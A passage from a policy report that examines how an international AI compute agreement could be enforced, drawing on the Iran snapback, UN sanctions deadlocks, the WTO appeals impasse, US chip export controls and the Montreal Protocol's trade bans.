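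The team has less authority than the UN panel had. The Council had urged all states to cooperate with the panel, which reported to the Council and its sanctions committee. No government has a comparable reason to cooperate with MSMT. If the team wants the UN to sanction a company, one of its member governments must propose this to the committee, and Russia or China can block the proposal there. The eleven states can impose their own sanctions, but other governments have no duty to apply them.

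MSMT also lacks the panel's mixed membership. The panel's eight experts included one from Russia and one from China, which gave both countries some influence over the investigation but made its findings harder to dismiss as Western propaganda. MSMT consists of the United States and its partners. The team has high confidence in its conclusions but says it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites. A government that distrusts the United States is less likely to share that confidence.

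A similar team for AI chips would be fairly easy to set up. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could pool sales records and customs data, and publish what they learned about a protected state's computing centre. Their companies make the restricted goods and could respond to a finding by refusing to sell. This would be an advantage over MSMT, whose members cannot withhold North Korean workers from Russia.

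### How the snapback clause works

In Iran's case, the Council tried to deal with the veto in advance. Under the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme and allow monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The other participants were the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which suspended the earlier UN sanctions and was to run for ten years.

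Western governments expected that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China might veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore contained a snapback clause, with these steps:

1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance". It does not need any other state's agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
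3. To continue the relief, the resolution needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days without another vote.

Under the clause, the Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief rather than whether to impose sanctions. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore restore them by vetoing the relief, and no other permanent member can use its veto to stop their return.

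Reuters' *UN Security Council blocks bid to end Iran sanctions* (2025) reports that Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. They could not have waited much longer, because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. If they had notified the Council in late September, the 30-day period would not have ended before the resolution expired.

South Korea held the presidency that month and put forward the required draft, according to CGTN's *UN Security Council fails to extend Iran sanctions relief* (2025). On 19 September, four members voted for it (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to UN coverage of the meeting. The draft was five votes short of adoption, so the Western permanent members did not need their vetoes to block it.

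The clause still decided the outcome. If the Council had instead voted on whether to impose sanctions, and every member had kept to the same position, Russia and China would have stopped them:

| Question | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue relief (actual vote) | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions return |
| Impose sanctions (hypothetical vote) | 9 | 4, including Russia and China | 2 | Vetoed |

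A week later, on 26 September, Russia and China proposed extending the resolution by six months, until 18 April 2026, to allow more time for diplomacy. The vote was again four in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to UN coverage. France said Iran had refused to take concrete steps, including resuming cooperation with inspectors and disclosing the location of 450 kg of enriched uranium. Russia's representative said afterwards, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

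The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, took the opposite view. It treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September and restored the Iran committee's website and sanctions list. The measures include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and an asset freeze, and they require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment.

A snapback clause can make a response much harder to block, but the process is automatic only once a government is willing to start it. France's representative said in the September debate that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, so the participants had waited about six years to use the clause.

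### The legal dispute over the snapback

Russia and China deny that the three European governments had the right to use the clause. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and China argues that this forced Iran to scale back its compliance. Russia says the Europeans also broke their commitments under the deal and so lost the right to enforce it against Iran.

Another objection, reported by Telangana Today, is that the Europeans bypassed the deal's dispute mechanism, which allowed 35 days to settle a complaint. A letter circulated as a UN (2025) document likewise argues that a referral under the deal has to come before anyone notifies the Council. Russia and China conclude that the snapback never took effect and that all the restrictions ended for good when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October.

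Britain replied in the debate of 19 September that the clause requires only a participant's notification. France says that Iran exceeded every limit in the deal and that France never violated its own obligations. France also says, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), that the UN Secretary-General acknowledged the return of the sanctions.

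The resolution's wording seems to favor the Europeans. The clause depends on what the notifying state "believes", and it does not require that state to use the deal's dispute mechanism first. A separate paragraph only "encourages" participants to use that mechanism. The three governments had in any case opened a dispute in January 2020, though critics deny that they completed the process. The argument that the Europeans lost their rights through their own violations is harder to settle because the resolution does not address it.

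The argument that UN sanctions on Iran ended when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October adds little, because it depends on whether the snapback was valid. A valid snapback restored the old sanctions three weeks before the expiry, and they no longer relied on resolution 2231. If the snapback was invalid, the remaining UN restrictions ended when the resolution expired.

The outcome depended on the Council's response as well as the clause's wording. The United States had tried to use the same clause in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the UN (2020), it argued that resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, which its withdrawal from a non-binding deal could not remove. Most Council members, including Britain and France, rejected the claim. The Council president took no action, and the Secretariat did not restore the sanctions.

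In 2025 most members and the Secretariat accepted the notification, and the sanctions returned, at least for the states that recognise them. Iran's deputy ambassador objected, in a speech printed by the Iranian newspaper Kayhan, that the Council's failure to act in September could not validate an unlawful procedure. But under the clause, sanctions return if the Council fails to act, so this objection works only if the notification was invalid. An AI agreement with a similar clause would need to specify who may use it, whether a state that has itself broken the agreement keeps that right, and who settles disputes about either question.

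### A committee without a chair and a panel without experts

The snapback also revived the 2006 Iran sanctions committee and authorised its panel of experts for a year. Council members still had to agree on appointments to both.

Council members normally negotiate all their committee chairs as a single package. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that the elected members first agree on a list, which the five permanent members then have to approve. Russia and China refused any package that included the Iran committee, which they say no longer exists. The United States, Britain and France insisted on including it. As a result, none of the Council's committees had a chair at the start of July, the longest such gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979.

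The dispute therefore disrupted work unrelated to Iran. The working group on children in armed conflict, for example, had a backlog of seven reports. The Council's rotating presidents took over only the most urgent tasks, such as requests for exemptions, partly because some members thought that carrying on all the work as usual would reduce the pressure to reach a deal. China, which held the presidency in May, chose not to circulate the Iran committee's report, so Colombia circulated it in June.

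To break the deadlock, Colombia proposed that the Iran committee appoint its own chair separately, after which the Council would announce the other committees' chairs. The three Western powers were willing to separate the issues, but Russia and China objected because the plan required the Iran committee to meet, which would have implied that it existed. In August, Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that there was still no agreement.

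Staffing the panel of experts also required consensus, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). The UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates in April 2026, but diplomats told The National that China and Russia rejected them. The panel did no work during the year for which it was authorised.

The panel had never had any members, and its mandate was due to end on 26 September 2026. The United States drafted a resolution to extend the mandate for another year, but Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September, which abolished the panel. Eleven Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

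Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports that Russia's envoy said he voted against the panel because the committee it served was illegitimate. The United States said the panel's experts would have exposed forbidden military cooperation between Iran and its partners. Both explanations may be true, and Russia's legal argument would be convenient for it even if it were sincere.

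Blocking the appointments achieved as much as the veto and attracted less attention. A veto is a public vote, and since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate after each one, but it holds none when a candidate is rejected in a committee. At the debate on 1 October, Britain's ambassador said that the veto would make the Council's work harder but that the sanctions still bound every UN member, according to the British foreign ministry's statement *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*.

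Other governments block appointments too. Security Council Report says the United States apparently opposed Colombia as chair of the Haiti committee during a quarrel between the two countries' presidents, and Colombia gave up the post. The Council was also deadlocked over the next UN Secretary-General in early December 2026, after ten informal votes. Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reports that the leading candidate had 11 supporters but faced opposition from two permanent members. The Secretariat's position had mattered in both snapback disputes, so the veto over its leader may affect how the UN treats automatic clauses.

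Some scrutiny of Iran continues outside the Council. In September 2026 the IAEA's 35-nation board, where Russia and China have no veto, called on Iran to remedy its non-compliance. It also asked for a report to the Council, its first such referral in 20 years. But IAEA inspectors have had little access since the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

The United States also plans an independent panel of several countries to monitor the sanctions (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). An Associated Press report carried by NDTV mentions the team that monitors sanctions on North Korea as a possible model. The American ambassador did not explain how the panel would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

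Liberia suggested, as an alternative, that the UN Secretariat report on Iran until the committee could function again. The Council would have to request those reports, and it is unclear whether members would accept the request as a procedural matter, which cannot be vetoed.

### Blocked appointments at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a similar problem when the United States blocked appointments. Before 1995, a country that lost a trade dispute could prevent the other members from adopting the ruling. The WTO reversed this rule, so members adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them object. The winner can always ensure adoption by not objecting.

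The losing side could still appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a group of seven people, three of whom heard each appeal. WTO members appointed these seven by consensus. Under WTO rules, members were supposed to fill vacancies as they arose, but they had no way to do so if one member refused.

From 2017 the United States blocked all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, arguing that the body had exceeded its authority. By December 2019 only one of its seven seats was filled, too few to hear a new appeal. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a losing country can block the otherwise automatic adoption of a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. The United States did this in January 2023, after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

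The European Union, China and several other members responded in 2020 by creating their own appeals procedure, with a separate pool of arbitrators. It works for countries that agree to use it, but the United States did not join. Like MSMT, the procedure lets willing governments continue without the one blocking them, but it gives them no authority over that government.

### How much an automatic clause can protect

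The Iranian case suggests that automatic clauses protect the obligation but not the institutions that carry it out, though the other two cases fit this pattern less well.

| | North Korea | Iran | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Continues because it has no end date | Returned automatically, but Russia and China deny it | Rulings take effect automatically unless the loser appeals |
| Finding of a breach | A Council finding is open to veto | One participant's notification was enough | Panels still issue rulings |
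| Monitoring | Russia vetoed the panel in 2024 | Russia and China vetoed the panel in 2026 | Members bring complaints themselves |
| Appointments | No panel left to staff | No chair and no experts | The United States blocked new appeal judges |

The North Korean sanctions stayed in force without a snapback clause because they never needed renewal. Open-ended sanctions are simpler than snapback and avoid disputes about whether the clause was triggered correctly. They do not help when the Council has lifted an obligation or never imposed one.

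At the WTO, the automatic rule failed to protect even the obligation, because an appealed ruling could not be adopted until an appeals body had heard the case, and one member could keep that body empty. Snapback avoided this weakness because it required only a notification, 30 days and a failed vote. A state can therefore stop an automatic penalty if it can block a step the penalty depends on. If an AI agreement cut off chip sales automatically after an inspectorate reported a breach, a state that could keep the inspectorate unstaffed could also prevent the penalty.

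Even in Iran's case, the clause protected less than it seems to, because two of the states best able to supply Iran reject the legal duty it restored. The American ambassador said in October 2026 that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. No UN panel exists to check the claim, but if it is true, the restored arms embargo did not stop the delivery.

Institutions can also be made harder to block. Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions automatic but left the appointments to consensus. A monitoring body could instead have a permanent mandate, and its experts could stay in office until members agreed on successors. Security Council Report discusses similar ideas for committee chairs, including letting a vice-chair take over when there is no agreement, or allocating posts by alphabetical order or a random draw. These rules would remove the incentive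 to refuse agreement. They would not help much with the Iran committee, though, because it would still decide by consensus once it had a chair.

The IAEA is partial evidence that a sturdier design can work. It has its own permanent staff and a board without vetoes, and it kept reporting on Iran while the Security Council's panel had no members. But it needs Iran's cooperation to enter Iranian sites, which no rule about appointments can guarantee.

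MIRI's draft AI agreement shares a weakness with the WTO. If choosing the Director-General requires consensus, either the United States or China could leave the post vacant long before any breach and blame a disagreement about candidates. Keeping the previous Director-General in office until both sides agreed on a successor would solve most of this problem, although the first appointment would still need agreement.

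Snapback would be most useful against a protected state. In the earlier numerical example, a breach was worth 50 to the violator, and a patron that both vetoed sanctions and kept trading reduced the expected penalty to 6.4. Snapback would remove the effect of the veto and raise the expected penalty to 28.8, which is still too low to deter the breach because the patron would keep trading. If the patron also blocked the appointment of inspectors, and the chance of detection fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected penalty would drop to 18.

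A major state that makes its own chips might never accept a snapback clause. Russia and China accepted one in 2015, but it applied to Iran. A similar clause in an agreement on AI chips would require the United States and China to give up in advance their power to block penalties against themselves.

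## Denying chips through a coalition of supplier states

A few supplier states could start denying AI chips to a violator without a Security Council vote and before most countries had signed an agreement. The difficulty is keeping those states united for years while the target offers them money, threatens them, and builds its own factories.

### The argument for a partial coalition

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft agreement, has defended it against the objection that a halt is pointless unless every country joins. Its reply rests on four premises:

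1. The coalition controls goods that a large AI project needs and cannot replace.
2. Its members stay aligned, so none of them sells chips to outsiders or rents them unmonitored computing capacity.
3. Outsiders cannot rebuild the supply chain in time.
4. The chips that outsiders already own break down or become obsolete.

If all four hold, an outsider's computing capacity can only shrink. The team thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies were all members, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The industry's concentration in TSMC, ASML and three memory makers supports this.

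Coalition members must cooperate more closely to withhold finished chips than to withhold what a state needs to make its own. Making advanced chips requires lithography machines, memory and packaging, so one supplier that refuses to sell can hold a state back even if the others sell. The Dutch government, for example, could block access to EUV machines on its own. But a buyer of finished chips needs only one willing seller, so a single exporter or data-centre owner can undo everyone else's restrictions.

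The ageing of chips helps an embargo only if the limit on training is high. The isolated state's 5,000 H100s would need about 16 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, by which time they would be badly out of date, but they would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in six days. An embargo cannot prevent a run that small on hardware the state already owns. The MIRI team partly accepts this point, since it considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join.

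Better algorithms could also weaken the argument by reducing the number of chips a dangerous project needs. The team concedes that, in the extreme case, better algorithms could cancel the coalition's advantage, though it expects this to take a state with few chips many years. Its draft would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Such a ban cannot stop projects from using methods that researchers have already published.

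The team would rather turn outsiders into members than contain them indefinitely. The coalition would offer them supervised time on its computing clusters, and wealthier members would share the cost of monitoring with poorer ones. It would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, which would also protect its members' firms from competitors that spend nothing on compliance.

### If China stays outside

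The MIRI team's argument doesn't require universal membership, but it assumes that both the United States and China belong. Today's coalition is a loose group of American allies with China as its target, which changes every premise of the argument to some degree.

| Premise | China inside | China outside |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hard-to-replace goods | Nearly complete | Strong for EUV machines and the best memory, but China makes its own AI chips and refines minerals that the coalition needs |
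| Alignment of members | Outsiders have little to retaliate with | China can reward suppliers that sell and punish those that refuse |
| Rebuilding the supply chain | Most outsiders start from almost nothing | China has already rebuilt part of it |
| Ageing of existing chips | Outsiders' stocks shrink | New Chinese chips replace old ones |

A stock of chips stops shrinking once production matches losses. Suppose a country made 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and each lasted five years. However long the embargo continued, its stock would settle at 500,000, about three times what a 180-day run of 10^27 FLOP requires. These numbers are invented, but in general an embargo on chips limits the stock of a state with its own factories without eliminating it. To reduce the stock, the coalition has to hold down production by withholding chipmaking machines and parts.

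A coalition without China could thus make a forbidden training run later and smaller, but it could not promise to prevent one. Delay helps a country that keeps developing AI, as the United States does under its present export controls. It is less useful to a coalition that has halted its own development, since China would catch up during the halt and then carry on. The MIRI team makes the same objection to a halt by the leading country alone. China could also protect another state and sell it chips that the coalition refused to supply.

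### How American rules bind foreign firms

Many of the companies that a supplier coalition depends on are outside the United States, which has sometimes restricted their exports without waiting for their governments to agree. It does this through extraterritorial export controls, which bind a foreign firm because its product relies on the controlling state's technology. American law has two main versions of these controls. The first covers a foreign product if controlled American parts exceed a certain share of its value, usually 25%. Lawyers call a smaller share *de minimis*.

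The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can apply to a product with no American parts. It covers a product if the maker used specified American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from them, and the product is going to a restricted buyer or place.

Suppose a Chinese company orders an AI chip from TSMC. Engineers design the chip with American software, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, partly with American machines. The chip never enters the United States, but TSMC still needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. If TSMC shipped the chip without one, BIS could add TSMC to its Entity List, and suppliers would then need licences to send TSMC American technology. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), the major foreign chip firms comply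 because losing access to American software, customers and banks would do them too much harm.

The United States also uses the rule to bargain with governments. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted controls of their own. A government could therefore keep control over its own companies' licences by imposing similar restrictions. South Korea, home of the two largest HBM makers, did not get the exemption.

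Applying American export law to foreign companies that use American technology makes it harder for a reluctant ally to break the coalition, as long as its companies need that technology. It also gives those companies, and their Chinese customers, a reason to replace it. Because the obligation comes from American law rather than a treaty, it lasts only as long as the American government wants it to.

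### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The controls on shipments left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in another country. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

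On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against such rentals, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

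A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

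Using 750 chips at the speed assumed earlier, a company could perform about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit could still pass MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 180 days would take more than 200 rentals of that size, and the company would have to connect them. BIS anticipated this by counting the combined capacity of data centres linked to work as a single system. The American rule therefore restricts the largest training runs much more than runs near MIRI's threshold.

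The threshold is still low by earlier American standards. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Checking a customer's customers

An exporter can rarely see who is using a chip in a foreign data centre, so BIS requires the exporter to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about a forbidden use.

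According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the duty extends beyond the direct customer to a renter from an unrestricted country if the renter trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. This closes an obvious loophole, but a chip seller must now understand business relationships at least two steps removed from its own sale.

The rule also affects chips already abroad. A data centre operator that begins to use them for a restricted customer above the threshold needs a new authorisation, even if it had no part in importing them (National Law Review, 2026; WilmerHale). Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle what happens to those that apply but have no licence by then.

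Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use, because BIS sees a higher risk there that buyers will pass chips on. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion by restricting imports and making Entity List designations. That would put pressure on governments as well as firms.

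BIS will decide applications case by case rather than banning everything outright, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which implied that it lacked that power, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law.

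BIS now maintains that its 2023 controls already made some rentals illegal. It says they covered chips exported "for" a Chinese company, including a company that used more than half of a foreign data centre's computing capacity. A data centre could cite the bureau's earlier advice to challenge this interpretation. The new rule took effect too recently to tell how many rentals it will stop.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

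The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That rule would have divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought American chips freely, while arms-embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Each remaining country could have imported roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, and could have doubled its allowance by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards.

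This was the closest the United States has come to a membership scheme for chips, in which members would get better access in return for helping to enforce the restriction. The scheme never went into operation. Industry and several American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

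The administration kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which applies worldwide. It dropped the general offer of more chips in return for alignment, although BIS will still consider the quality of the five new countries' export controls when it reviews licences for them. Governments outside the favoured group had no vote on the Diffusion Rule, and Völkerrechtsblog objects that they had no forum to contest their classification. A treaty with the same arrangement would probably cause the same resentment.

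### Coalitions blocked from within

The existing forum for coordinating export controls is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has maintained common lists of arms and dual-use goods since 1996. It makes decisions by consensus, and Russia is a member. According to Völkerrechtsblog, Russia has effectively blocked new controls on emerging technologies, including advanced semiconductors, since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a member but benefits from Russia's refusals.

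Even without Russia, Wassenaar would be a weak way to deny chips. Its members agree on which goods need a licence, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one. Members of the West's Cold War export committee could veto each other's sales, but Wassenaar members cannot.

The United States therefore acted outside the group, imposing its own chip controls in October 2022 and then negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, the two other main producers of chipmaking machines. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which was already keeping ASML's EUV machines out of China, followed in September with controls on some of the company's older deep-ultraviolet machines. Both governments acted under their own laws, and neither named China as the target.

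Russia could not obstruct these separate decisions, but they were slow. About eleven months passed between the American controls and the Dutch ones, which gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. Each of the three governments also had its own list and licensing office, and could relax its controls without asking the others. In November 2026, US senators were still considering proposals to align allied restrictions.

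The leading supplier can also weaken a restriction itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, changed the US policy on selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with volume limits and independent testing. US allies had no vote on the change. The Netherlands and Japan had given up sales of machines to keep China from making advanced chips, and the United States was now prepared to sell China some of those chips. This makes it harder for the Dutch government to justify to ASML the company's lost sales.

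Agencies within a single government can also disagree. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of such disagreement. In a coalition of five supplier states, officials in far more than five agencies could therefore delay a decision.

### Retaliation with minerals

China has no vote in a Western supplier coalition, but it can penalize the members by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China imposed controls on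 seven rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and military equipment. China has about 70% of the world's rare-earth refining capacity, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026).

China sharply expanded these controls in October 2025. The new rules also covered foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). China was using the American method of binding foreign companies through their inputs, though the usual American threshold is 25%. President Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

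After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States withheld the tariff and suspended its Affiliates Rule. BIS had issued that rule in September, extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025) and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describe the suspensions as an exchange.

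China had stopped the United States from tightening one control, but the core restrictions remained. Without the Affiliates Rule, a listed Chinese company may be able to obtain restricted goods through an unlisted subsidiary. But the companies already on the list stayed there, and Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The sale of H200s came later, and the Busan exchange is not enough to show that pressure over minerals caused it.

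Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended them to 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026; The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). China also extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Exporters still need licences for these minerals, and China still forbids sales to American military users. Either side could restore its measures quickly.

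The remote-access rule showed that this pressure has limits. The United States issued it during the truce, on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry still extended its suspension of the minerals ban. It may have considered the rule tolerable or been saving its leverage for the January deadline.

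In the deterrence calculation used earlier, retaliation lowers the chance of a response, much as a veto does. Unlike a veto, retaliation can become less effective over time if governments stockpile minerals and pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. The United States could also answer China with threats of its own. A smaller supplier such as the Netherlands has less to threaten China with, so a lasting coalition would probably need to compensate members that China singled out.

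### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging precedent for a coalition that grows by restricting trade. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams and to clean electronics. Negotiators feared that production would move to countries that did not join.

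Article 4 of the protocol therefore required parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The parties later banned imports from non-parties of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They also considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided it was impractical. A non-party could be exempted from the restrictions if the parties found that it was meeting the protocol's limits.

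By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success. Once enough countries belonged, staying out meant losing access to most of the market. The threat was also believable, because banning the trade protected parties against production moving abroad.

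The dates make it hard to separate the effect of the trade ban from that of other inducements. China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol and asked for help with the cost of replacing CFCs. In 1990 the parties created a fund for developing countries, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. The money and extra time may have mattered as much to both countries as the threat to their trade.

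South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for the trade ban. South Korea had large export industries to protect, and it joined in 1992 without relying on the fund. Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, but it limited its use of CFCs anyway, which makes sense if it feared for its exports. But these are only two cases, and parties seldom had to carry out the threat, so there is little direct evidence of how much a ban would have hurt.

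A few companies dominate AI chip production, as a few dominated CFC production, and this would help a coalition restrict supply. Very few countries could build an advanced chip factory, whereas many could have built a CFC plant, so a coalition could deny chips to outsiders more effectively than the parties to the Montreal Protocol could deny CFCs.

Persuading outsiders to join would be harder. Chemical companies developed substitutes for CFCs, so countries could give up the chemicals and keep their refrigerators. Large-scale AI training has no substitute for chips, and a government that expects a military advantage from AI would give up much more by joining. Supervised access to the coalition's computers would make up for some of this loss, but the government still could not train whatever models it wanted.

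Import bans would also be harder to apply to AI. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator but can't tell by inspecting a car whether it was designed with the help of a forbidden AI model. The Montreal parties gave up on this kind of ban when they exempted goods made with CFCs but not containing them. The certification scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues would depend on such a ban. The MIRI team's narrower ban on foreign AI services would be easier to enforce.

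The two cases also differ in who joined early. The protocol could not enter into force until countries representing two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European producers were all early members. Its trade ban then worked on countries with smaller CFC industries, and the parties never had to use it against a superpower that made the restricted goods itself. The nearest equivalent for chips would be a joint ban by the United States and China against everyone else.

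## How chips reach a restricted state, and how many

The effect of a supplier coalition's restrictions depends on how many chips still reach the restricted state. China under American export controls is the best-measured case. A restricted state can buy chips under licence, smuggle them, rent them abroad, make its own or keep using the ones it has, and China has done all of these. China is a self-supplying power and makes far more chips than an isolated or protected state could, but a smaller country could use smugglers and foreign data centres in much the same way.

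### Licensed sales

The American controls set limits on performance, and Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that stayed within them. About one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them weakened models such as the H20, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports up to April 2025 at almost $18 billion, but only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. China paid roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than twice the H100's release price, although part of that was for fast memory, which isn't counted in H100-equivalents.

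In April 2025 the United States banned sales of the H20 as well. It reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*. China then restricted H20 imports. While the US ban lasted, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites, so some buyers probably switched from licensed chips to smuggled ones.

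In December 2025, President Trump cleared a much better chip, the H200, for sale to China. The H200 matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The January 2026 rule on case-by-case licences requires exporters to show that the sales will not reduce supply to American customers and that the buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China may import no more than half the number sold in the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*, and the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue.

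In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for the first six months. They show large approvals, but other reports suggest that few of the chips reached Chinese data centres.

| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by the United States in that period | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
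| Reported ceiling on Beijing's approvals | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to large internet companies | about 10,000 each to several firms |

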